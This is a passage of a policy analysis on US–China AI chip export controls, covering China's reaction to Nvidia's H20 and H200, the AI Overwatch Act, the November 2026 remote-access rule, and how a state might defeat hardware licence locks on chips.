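In mid-July 2025 Jensen Huang announced during a visit to Beijing that Washington would let Nvidia resume H20 sales. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-espionage, warned on WeChat that foreign manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into chips, devices and software and use them to control equipment remotely or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification.

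The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it claimed that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. As grounds, it said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20s sold in China and submit supporting documents.

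The CAC cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. If officials find a significant security risk, all three laws let them summon the company responsible and require it to fix the problem. Geopolitechs pointed out that a summons is not normally a penalty. Fines for a company that broke these rules would probably not exceed 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

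A cybersecurity review would have been much more serious than a summons. The CAC opened one into Micron, a US memory chip maker, in March 2023 and ruled seven weeks later that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese firms became wary of the company. The CAC did not mention a review when it summoned Nvidia, but the Micron case gave Chinese buyers good reason to consider the possibility.

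### Was there a backdoor?

The CAC published no evidence of a backdoor and did not name the American experts it cited. The German technology site heise online wrote in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) that it knew of no confirmation that such advanced tracking and shutdown technology existed. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives a clue to the CAC's sources. It mentions Tom Cotton's bill and Bill Foster's remark that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. However, Foster is a congressman, and his remark was about tracking, not shutdown.

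The CAC may have been thinking of work like Petrie's when it referred to shutdown, since he used the H100, of which the H20 is a slimmed-down version, to argue that a firmware lock was feasible. But nobody had yet built the lock he proposed, so "mature" exaggerated the state of shutdown technology, though it fairly described parts of the tracking technology.

Nvidia immediately denied the accusation, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It cannot easily prove this with documents, because a hidden function could be anywhere in the chip or its firmware. Nvidia also signs the firmware, so a buyer who is satisfied with the current version still has to trust the next one. The buyer can refuse updates, but would then miss security fixes.

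Commenters on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, raised technical objections to the CAC's theory. One asked how a shutdown command would reach a GPU that sits inside a computer and does not handle its network traffic. Another noted that a Chinese server farm might block remote connections altogether. Neither objection applies to a licence that expires offline.

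### Why a Chinese buyer would worry

The Chinese government had grounds for concern even without finding a backdoor. Cotton and Huizenga had introduced bills in May that could lead to some chips being disabled, and Foster had publicly called for a lock at start-up. After Washington's reversals over the H20, a Chinese official could reasonably expect similar reversals in how it used any power over installed chips. The United States has itself restricted Huawei's equipment in American telephone networks for fear of what the Chinese government could do with it.

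Sources close to the CAC told George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, that the regulator was worried about future risks, amid warnings that the United States might one day threaten China's security by disabling Nvidia chips remotely (Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*). This worry is more defensible than the claim that the H20 already had a backdoor.

The prospect of a shutdown also makes a chip worth less to a company. Suppose a company plans to use a chip for five years and thinks that at the start of each year there is a 10 per cent chance Washington will switch it off permanently. The company can expect about 3.7 years of use, 26 per cent less than from a chip that nobody can switch off. A Chinese chip that did a quarter less work for the same price would be about as good a purchase. This probably understates the worry, because a shutdown would stop all of the company's American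 chips at once. A company could protect itself by running part of its work on Chinese chips, even if they were worse.

### Warnings to buyers

The pressure on Chinese buyers came partly through state media. On 1 August a WeChat account of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary asking how it could trust Nvidia. The company had to produce "convincing security proofs", according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*.

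The commentary never appeared in print, though many news organisations treated it as the newspaper's official view. David Bandurski of the China Media Project said the paper reserves its opinion pages for serious signals from the leadership. The post was a chatty piece by a young commentator, with a video version, and Bandurski saw it as an attempt to make Nvidia uncomfortable. On 10 August another WeChat account, linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, described the H20 as neither advanced, environmentally friendly nor safe, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it (Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025)).

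Regulators also wrote to companies directly, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The notices discouraged firms from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, but did not ban it. In some, regulators asked why a company was buying H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether it needed to, and whether it had found any security problems in the hardware. The CAC and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, so the evidence for these letters comes from press reports.

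The effect on Nvidia's sales is better documented. At the end of August, the company estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, Fortune reported. Actual sales were about $50 million, or 1 to 2.5 per cent of the estimate. Chen wrote that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, and that he expected Chinese demand to stay strong despite the summons.

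Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and growing competition, according to TrendForce. Chinese regulators were also promoting domestic chips at the time, so the shortfall does not show how much effect the backdoor accusation had by itself.

### From warnings to orders

In September 2025 the CAC went further and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to the Financial Times (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*, 2025). Bloomberg reported similar information from its own sources (*China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*, 2025).

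The Chinese government never announced this order. When reporters asked about it, a foreign ministry spokesman did not confirm it and said that China opposed trade and technology practices that discriminate against specific countries, according to Chinascope's summary of a Singapore newspaper report. Nvidia may have lost fewer sales because of the order than the headlines suggested. Ghosh and Bajwa (2025) noted in *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* that demand for the chip had been lukewarm and that some large firms had decided not to buy it.

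The reported reason for the September order was regulators' conclusion that Chinese chips were as good as or better than those Nvidia could legally sell in China, rather than any concern about backdoors. They reached this conclusion after calling in Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers to compare their products with Nvidia's.

On 15 May 2026 Beijing also stopped granting import permits for a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2, which Chinese AI companies had been buying because they could not get H200s. Huang was in Beijing that week, accompanying President Trump on a state visit, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*, which cited the Financial Times.

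### Rationing the H200

The H200 was a harder case for Chinese regulators because Chinese chips cannot yet match some of its capabilities. Beijing conditionally approved some purchases in January 2026, the same month BIS relaxed its own policy, but the chips were slow to arrive.

In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s. Each company had to apply, stating how many it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August (Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips,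 but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Many went to Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

By November, scarcity had driven up prices on the mainland while about 600,000 H200s waited in Hong Kong. Mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules permit, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Companies would not place orders of that size if they feared a hidden switch in every Nvidia product.

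Even a university with military ties was still buying Nvidia chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works on missiles and military aircraft, paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s in October 2026, according to its procurement record, which Reuters reported in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The chips were for the management school, so they may have had no military use, but the university also rented access to H200s and other Nvidia chips under five contracts that year.

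The Chinese government has also objected to American restrictions. In November 2026 its officials warned Washington that further limits on chip exports would disrupt global supply chains, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Beijing apparently wants Chinese companies to be free to buy American chips, but wants to decide for itself how many they buy.

### Security, bargaining or protection

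Chinese government statements and press reports support several explanations for this behaviour. The government gave security as its reason for the summons, which fits the August notices, as they were strictest for government and security work. Beijing had similarly restricted Tesla cars and iPhones in certain institutions and places. But the H20 had been on sale in China since late 2023, and the CAC summoned Nvidia only after US lawmakers and the White House had taken up chip tracking. This timing is consistent with a fear of future controls and does not suggest that engineers had found something in the chip.

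Some analysts saw the restrictions as pressure in trade talks. The summons came days after a round of US-China talks in Stockholm, and the order against the RTX Pro 6000D came in the same week as talks in Madrid. Chen thought the summons was mainly a signal to a domestic audience, but that it also let China present itself as a buyer that could walk away. Bargaining could explain the timing, but it does less to explain why the restrictions lasted. China got permission to buy better chips in December 2025, and 11 months later it was still refusing large imports. If it was bargaining, it may have wanted concessions on something other than chips.

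National pride seems to have played a part. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that the United States wanted China to keep using America's fourth-best chip. Chinese officials found the remark "insulting", and the CAC and two other agencies stepped up their efforts against the H20, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

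Protecting Chinese chipmakers is the best explanation for why the restrictions have lasted so long. In the notices, officials asked companies to justify buying American chips, and they had introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 did not meet. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, thought Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to reserve enough of the market for Huawei to sell every chip it could make, while letting companies buy H20s for the rest. The rationing of H200s a year later fits his account.

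Protectionism and security concerns also reinforce each other, since a country that fears losing foreign chips has a reason to build up its own. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training AI models and to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models for users). That would help Huawei, whose chips are better suited to inference than to training. It would also limit the damage from a cut-off, because losing training chips would delay the next model but not interrupt existing services, as losing inference chips would.

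### What this means for a locked chip

Chips can be sold under export-control relief only if both the United States and China permit the sales. In July, Beijing was reportedly considering a ceiling of less than a quarter of the AI chips that BIS had approved for sale to China. If the same ceiling applied to the agreement in the earlier scenario, China would stop taking deliveries within ten months. The United States could then threaten to withhold the other 280,000 chips, but the threat would have little force because Beijing would already have decided to do without them.

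A lock would make the chips even less attractive. The CAC objected to a control that nobody had shown to exist, and it would have far more evidence for objecting to one that Nvidia had announced. Chinese chipmakers would also have an obvious argument for more protection. US negotiators would therefore probably have to put the lock on a better chip than the H200. Mainland prices suggest that Chinese companies value Blackwell chips very highly, although the prices of smuggled chips also reflect the smuggler's risk.

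Disclosing the lock would not be enough to make Beijing accept it. The Chip Security Act was a public bill, and the CAC still cited it as a reason for suspicion. The foreign ministry's complaint about discrimination would also apply to a lock that the United States put only on chips for China. Putting the same lock on every exported chip would address that complaint but would annoy customers elsewhere.

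Still, the H20 case is weak evidence that China would refuse a lock it had negotiated. Washington offered the H20 on its own terms, and China's commerce ministry denied having asked for it. Lutnick described the sale as a way to keep China dependent. Nobody proposed a disclosed control with agreed limits on its use. In 2025, Chinese officials publicly objected to secret backdoors and to tracking imposed by American law. Under an agreement, China would have accepted the conditions for withdrawing access and would be getting chips it had asked for.

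Beijing also allowed many purchases while it was issuing warnings. Its August 2025 notices did not rule out commercial use of the H20, and a year later it let in only as many H200s as it could do without. It could treat locked chips the same way, keeping them out of government and military systems and rationing them for commercial training. Withdrawing the licenses would then mainly affect the training that the scenario's agreement limits, and most Chinese services would keep running. That might make a lock easier for Beijing to accept, though its negotiators would probably ask for a share in controlling it.

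## Doing without a lock: refusing sales or renting computing power

A lock would need the agreement of Congress, a chipmaker and Beijing, and some people involved in US chip policy would rather do without one. The United States could refuse to sell China its strongest chips, so there would be nothing to take back. Or it could keep the chips in data centres run by American or allied companies and let Chinese customers rent time on them.

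### The case for refusing sales

Refusing to sell chips has strong support in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills in the final defence package, would give Congress a role in approving AI chip exports to China and bar sales of the strongest chips. Brian Mast introduced the House version, which would require the administration to notify Congress before approving such exports to China, Russia and several other countries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by a joint resolution of disapproval.

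FDD Action (2026), the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, pointed out that Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since 1976. The comparison fits because sellers lose control of both missiles and chips on delivery, so objections have to come before they ship. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, goes further than the bill. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he argues that the safeguards in BIS's H200 rule will not keep the chips from China's military and that the only sensible policy is to bar all AI chip exports to China.

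Under the arms-sale procedure, the president can veto a joint resolution blocking a sale, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way.

Even so, some of President Trump's allies thought the bill took too much power from him. In January 2026 the activist Laura Loomer complained that it "hands veto power to Congress" and that a Democratic speaker could use it to "greenlight" sales to China, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Her second claim is wrong, because a resolution of disapproval can only block a sale. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a similar criticism. Mast replied that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s to China, but added, "I advise the opposite."

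### The Senate version

Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced a stricter version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in April 2026. It has no procedure for disapproving a sale, but it would require Commerce to send Congress each proposed export licence 30 days in advance and to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" will keep the buyer from helping China's military or intelligence services. An operating licence on the chip might count as such a mechanism.

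Few sales would get that far, because the bill would cancel every existing licence to export AI chips to Chinese companies and require Commerce to refuse new applications until it had given Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

For the strongest chips, the refusal has no end date. The bill sets the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP, BIS's measure of computing power) of 21,000, with a second test for how densely a chip packs that power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists TPPs of 15,832 for the H200, 20,919 for AMD's MI325X and 36,000 for Nvidia's Blackwell B200. The TPP threshold is therefore just above the MI325X, the strongest chip that BIS's January rule names.

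Data-centre chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 would face a much lower limit and be barred at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. That would probably rule out a new chip made for an agreement with China, even one with a lock built into its circuits. A firmware lock on the H200 could still be possible because that chip is older.

Accounts differ on how long the final bar would last. Eastland reported that it would cover Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. The Senate's defence bill had shortened it from two years, according to a July news report on Senator Jim Banks' website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the latest version as a ban with no end date, covering sales of the strongest chips as well as China's remote use of them.

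Both accounts could be right. The April bill has no end date but lets Commerce change the technical definition of a barred chip from 24 months after it submits the strategy. Commerce would first have to consult Congress and win a majority vote of an interagency committee. If negotiators cut the 24 months to 18, the ban would still have no end date, but Commerce could adjust it after that period. The released text should settle the question. The ban is not yet law.

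### What refusal gives up

A ban would leave the United States with less to offer China. If the president signed the package at the end of 2026 and an 18-month bar began immediately, no Blackwell chip could be sold to China before mid-2028, which is when China breaks the agreement in the earlier scenario. Until then, US negotiators could offer only H200-class chips and the prospect of better ones later, which a future Commerce Department might not allow.

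The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* described the bills as turning export control from a presidential bargaining chip into law that a future president "could not trade away over dinner". Banks and Warren want that constraint. A president who wanted to trade Blackwells for limits on AI training would first need Congress to change the law. That would be slow, but China might trust relief approved by Congress more than the kind Washington reversed twice over the H20.

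Supporters of refusing sales could answer that chips are more useful in a negotiation before they are sold. The Trump administration allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, and China made no commitment on AI. The United States can no longer offer those chips in exchange for such a commitment.

Jensen Huang mainly argues that refusing sales would give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, improve its chips and set global standards. The Business Times reported that he repeated this argument to congressional investigators on 1 December. Supporters of sales add that the revenue pays for research at US companies. They also argue that smuggling cases show that chips get past the controls, but don't show that tighter controls would work. Opponents of sales cite earlier testimony that export controls have slowed China's progress in AI chips.

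The main question is whether China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones. The Senate bill would require Commerce to answer that question in its strategy, and to estimate what China could do with only domestic chips. The record since 2025 supports refusing sales on this point. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and rationed the H200 while Washington was allowing sales of both, so Huawei had a protected market anyway. Blackwell chips might be different, because Chinese companies want them more and Huawei is further from matching them.

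### Renting chips that stay abroad

A Chinese AI developer can also use American chips without owning them. It opens an account with a company that runs a data centre in, say, Malaysia, uploads its code and training data, reserves a few thousand chips and downloads the finished model. The operator controls the machines throughout and meters their use to charge for it.

When relief takes the form of rented computing power, the operator withdraws it by closing the customer's account and stopping its jobs. The customer has no lock to break because it never had the chip. The operator can then rent the same machines to someone else, whereas no one can use a locked chip in Shanghai once its licence runs out.

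Closing an account doesn't take back what the customer has already computed. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a customer expecting a cut-off could download the latest copy and continue training on chips elsewhere. In the earlier scenario, China would keep any model it had finished on rented chips but would need other chips to complete a forbidden one.

Chinese companies have rented computing power this way for years. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis called ByteDance, TikTok's owner, a top customer of the US cloud companies Oracle and Google. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia under a deal worth up to $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The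 Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

The INF Tech deal also shows why the operator's nationality matters. The US government can order an American company to close an account and punish it if it refuses. It has less direct power over an Indonesian company, although it can cut off future supplies. The customer would also need a licence to own the machines abroad through a subsidiary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to November 2023.

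### Why rental is worth less to China

By renting, China would gain computing power but no chips, so it could not redirect hardware to other users in an emergency or keep it running after a dispute. The relief would also depend entirely on Washington's goodwill. But a customer that lost access would stop paying, while the owner of a locked chip would already have paid for it.

Renting also means sending data out of China, which Chinese law restricts. US authorities can also order an American operator to hand over data it stores. These problems are smaller for training a language model on public text than for running a service that handles Chinese users' records. Rental would therefore suit training best, which is also what Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use their H200s for.

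The main difficulty for the United States is knowing who the customer is. A Chinese developer can rent through a subsidiary, a reseller or a new company with no obvious link to China. An operator can see how many chips an account is using, so it should notice a very large training run. It would have more trouble noticing that several accounts belonged to the same developer, and no single operator would see all the work if the developer divided it among different operators.

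### Commerce's November 2026 rule

Until recently, the United States could hardly offer rented computing power as relief, because Chinese companies could already rent it. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. In November 2026 it issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

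The rule requires an export licence for advanced chips going to any data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The National Law Review calculated that 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s, would exceed this limit. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster had almost seven times that limit.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts providing this much computing power to Chinese companies, it needs permission for the change of use, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule excludes only systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

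Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are, including who owns them. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The limit still allows small customers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten data centres without exceeding it, as long as those sites had no other Chinese customers and did not share work with one another.

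WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres run by American companies abroad get no exemption. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could therefore still rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia without a licence under this rule, and the US government could cut off that customer more easily than any other.

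The rule makes renting computing power more useful as relief from export controls. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could license data centres to serve Chinese customers as part of an agreement and withdraw the licences if China broke the agreement. Unlike the owner of a chip in China, a data centre abroad would need a licence for as long as it served the customer. But WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which legal prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift.

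WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this, partly because BIS had asked Congress for a new law. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the Senate has not. If a court struck down the November rule before Congress acted, Chinese companies could go back to renting without permission, so Washington would have no relief to withdraw.

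Nvidia has responded by telling customers that it would not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which cited CNBC.

### Four forms of relief

Another option is to put the chips in a data centre in China that a foreign company owns and runs. Data could stay in the country, and the operator could close accounts as it would abroad. The table compares this with a sale, a sale with a lock and rental abroad. The times for locked chips assume that the lock works, renewal dates are evenly spread and owners hold no spare licences.

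| Form of relief | Who holds the machine | How fast access ends | What the buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | The buyer | Only undelivered chips can be withheld | Full use for the life of the chip, with data at home |
| Sale with a lock | The buyer | After 45 days on average with 90-day licences, or about 3 days with weekly ones | Chips and data at home, as long as the licences are renewed |
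| Rental abroad | A US or allied operator outside China | Within hours of an order to the operator | Computing power without the cost of buying chips, but data must leave China |
| Foreign-run data centre in China | A foreign operator on Chinese territory | Within hours if the operator still controls the site | Computing power with data at home, but no ownership |

A foreign-run data centre in China would be within reach of the government it is supposed to restrain. After breaking an agreement, Beijing could send police to the building and order the staff to keep the machines running. The operator could keep the administrator passwords abroad, but whoever seized the machines could reinstall their software, so the chips would still need a lock.

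An American company's data centre in China would also be hard to set up. Microsoft and Amazon offer cloud services in China through local partners, according to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, so a Chinese company would probably be involved in running the site. The Senate's April bill would treat even an American company's data centre in Shanghai as a buyer located in China, subject to the same bans.

The United States could let China buy H200s but only rent stronger chips. By TPP, about 158,000 rented B200s would match the 360,000 H200s delivered in the earlier scenario. If China broke the agreement, it would lose within hours half the computing power it had gained from the deal, even if the H200s had no lock. BIS would have to license the data centres. If the final AI Overwatch Act bans remote access to the most advanced chips, as Lau and colleagues expect, BIS could not license data centres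 to rent out B200s, leaving only weaker chips to rent.

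## Could a state that owns the chips break the lock?

An operating licence gives a seller leverage only if the chip still needs it after the agreement has collapsed. In the earlier scenario, the Chinese government would by then control 360,000 H200-class chips and could put any laboratory in the country to work on breaking the lock.

### From smuggler to state

A government that wants one large training run can spend more on unlocking a chip than the chip cost, and can ruin some chips in the process. Smugglers have to unlock chips cheaply enough to make a profit and secretly enough to avoid prison, and their customers want machines that will run for years.

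The CNAS researchers called a setting "openly adversarial" if the attacker spends very heavily and does not mind discovery, and "covertly adversarial" if the attacker spends a lot but wants to avoid detection. China would be at most a covert attacker while it appeared to keep the agreement, and could become an open one from the day it turned the inspectors away.

Designers have mostly planned for opponents weaker than a state. Petrie designed his security blocks, thousands of small locks spread across a chip, mainly to stop a secret $1 billion private project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He treats a government that openly attacks its own chips as the "ambitious" case. He points out that such a government might help design or make the chips, know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, and already own the equipment for physical attacks.

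The government could also start early, because the first chips in the scenario arrive 18 months before China breaks the agreement. A laboratory would probably need only a small number to study. The US supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cited replaced 0.45 per cent of its chips a year. At that rate, a stock of 360,000 would lose about 1,600 a year, and China could easily pass off a few dozen laboratory samples as failures unless the seller required owners to return broken chips. China could therefore know whether its attack worked before it defected, and the United States would not.

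*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) proposed a standard modelled on international nuclear inspections, under which attacks need not be impossible as long as they leave evidence that an inspector can find later. That would discourage a government from secretly unlocking thousands of chips while the agreement lasted. But once the government had turned the inspectors away, the other side would learn nothing new from evidence of tampering.

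### What one successful attack would unlock

Rohlf (2024), in an essay sceptical of such locks, argued that the cost of defeating them has to rise in proportion to the number of chips. Unlocking 360,000 chips costs far more than unlocking one if each needs its own attack, but if they all share a software flaw, an attacker who has paid to find it can unlock every chip for almost nothing more.

A flaw in the firmware could unlock every chip that runs it. Secure boot would not help, because the maker signed the faulty version and the chip accepts it as genuine. Petrie pointed out that an attacker could exploit one faulty release indefinitely on any chip last updated before that release. He proposed testing each version thoroughly, fixing any flaw, and having owners install the fixed version and raise the minimum version number stored on the chip.

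Firmware updates can fix flaws while the chips' owner cooperates. A regulator could demand proof of the update before issuing the next licence, so an owner who refused would soon have idle chips. Once a state defects, the regulator has no more licences to withhold. The state can keep the existing firmware on its chips, and nobody could then fix any flaw its laboratories found later.

Rohlf expected a state to extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and to try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest formally verifying the most important parts, which means proving mathematically that the software behaves as specified. They doubt anyone could do this for every component.

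A stolen signing key would also unlock every chip that relies on it. In 2022 the hacking group LAPSUS$ leaked files stolen from Nvidia, including two certificates for signing software. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Those certificates had expired and were for Windows software, not chip firmware. Nvidia presumably guards its firmware keys more closely.

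Petrie proposed keeping licence keys in specialised security hardware, requiring several parties to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If each monthly delivery in the scenario had its own key, a thief with one key could unlock 20,000 chips instead of 360,000. A thief with the firmware key could still remove a licence check that runs in firmware, but that key alone would not defeat the security blocks, which check licences in their own circuits.

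An owner could also tamper with the meter that counts the chip's work or the record of used licences. If ordinary software can rewrite the record, one method works on every chip, but if the record is stored in fuses, the owner probably has to physically tamper with each chip. Petrie suggested taking several readings of the chip's usage and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree, but he acknowledged that meter tampering is hard to prevent in general.

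Physical attacks on a chip normally unlock one chip at a time. They include disturbing the chip while it checks a licence and altering its circuits with specialised equipment. Petrie wrote that his 2024 firmware design is vulnerable to such attacks unless chipmakers change the hardware. He expected the attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Citing the CNAS report, he wrote that new chips could include a sturdier hardware version in two to four years.

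Ansari sees a more serious threat in a state tampering with chips before the sale, while a company is designing, making or packaging them. A change at that stage could weaken the lock in a whole production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for alterations. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden changes harder to find.

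### Hardware that resists its owner

Petrie's security blocks are meant to make physical attacks impractical by making the attacker repeat them thousands of times. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, the owner has to disable half of them, and each takes one minute on a circuit-editing machine. One chip would occupy the machine for about three and a half days. Any slip could ruin the chip, because the lock's transistors would sit beside the ones that do the computing.

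Thousands of blocks give no protection against a mistake in their design, since every copy would share it. An owner might find a way of computing that avoids the blocks, and could then use it on every chip. Petrie proposes combining blocks of different designs, and checking the layout to make sure every route through the chip passes several blocks.

One of his variants avoids cryptography in case an attacker can break it, perhaps with a quantum computer. The chip and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence has to contain 50 of them that the chip picks at random. After about 100 licences, the owner has seen at most 5,000 bits, so on average it knows 25 of the next 50 and has to guess the rest. If the chip takes a second to check each guess, trying all 2^25 possibilities (about 34 million) would take just over a year and produce one more month of use. After 18 months,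 as in the scenario, the owner would have seen at most 900 bits and would have to guess about 45 of the next 50, which would take around a million years at the same speed.

Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its operation. Such defences, which smart cards and payment terminals need, take up space, power and design effort. But even blocks five times as large would use only about 2.5 per cent of an H100's transistors, so design effort is probably the bigger problem.

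The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* puts the chip in a sealed enclosure with a separate processor that enforces the rules, and is meant to withstand even state-level attackers. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the system erases its secrets and can disable the chip. O'Gara and colleagues write that the system could disable the chip by deleting a key it needs to start, as some commercial security devices do, by blowing fuses, or by cracking the silicon with a thin layer of heat-producing material.

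AI chips are hard to seal because they give off hundreds of watts of heat, and much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. Tamper sensors may also need power during shipping, and a false alarm could destroy a working chip. If chips averaged one false alarm per thousand years of operation, a stock of 360,000 would lose about 360 a year. According to Ansari, the designers accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

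*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that tamper-proof chips are one to five years away and rates their feasibility as medium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is less optimistic, citing "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" that look difficult to overcome. Ansari, drawing on the CNAS report, estimates that protected chips would take another four years after development to become widespread. An agreement would not have to wait that long, because the seller could send China only protected chips.

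### How similar locks have fared

Nvidia has locked its own products against their owners before. In February 2021 it introduced the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that ran at half speed when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

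A month later, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lacked part of the mining limit. The cards accepted it because it had a genuine Nvidia signature, and the company could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The damage was limited because some other checks still worked and the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

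Nvidia put a revised limit on mining speed in later cards. In August 2021 NiceHash, which makes mining software, announced a way to reach 70 per cent of the cards' full speed (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). In May 2022 it announced a full unlock for some cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022), which independent testers confirmed. NiceHash soon got two models with a newer version of the limit to 90 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

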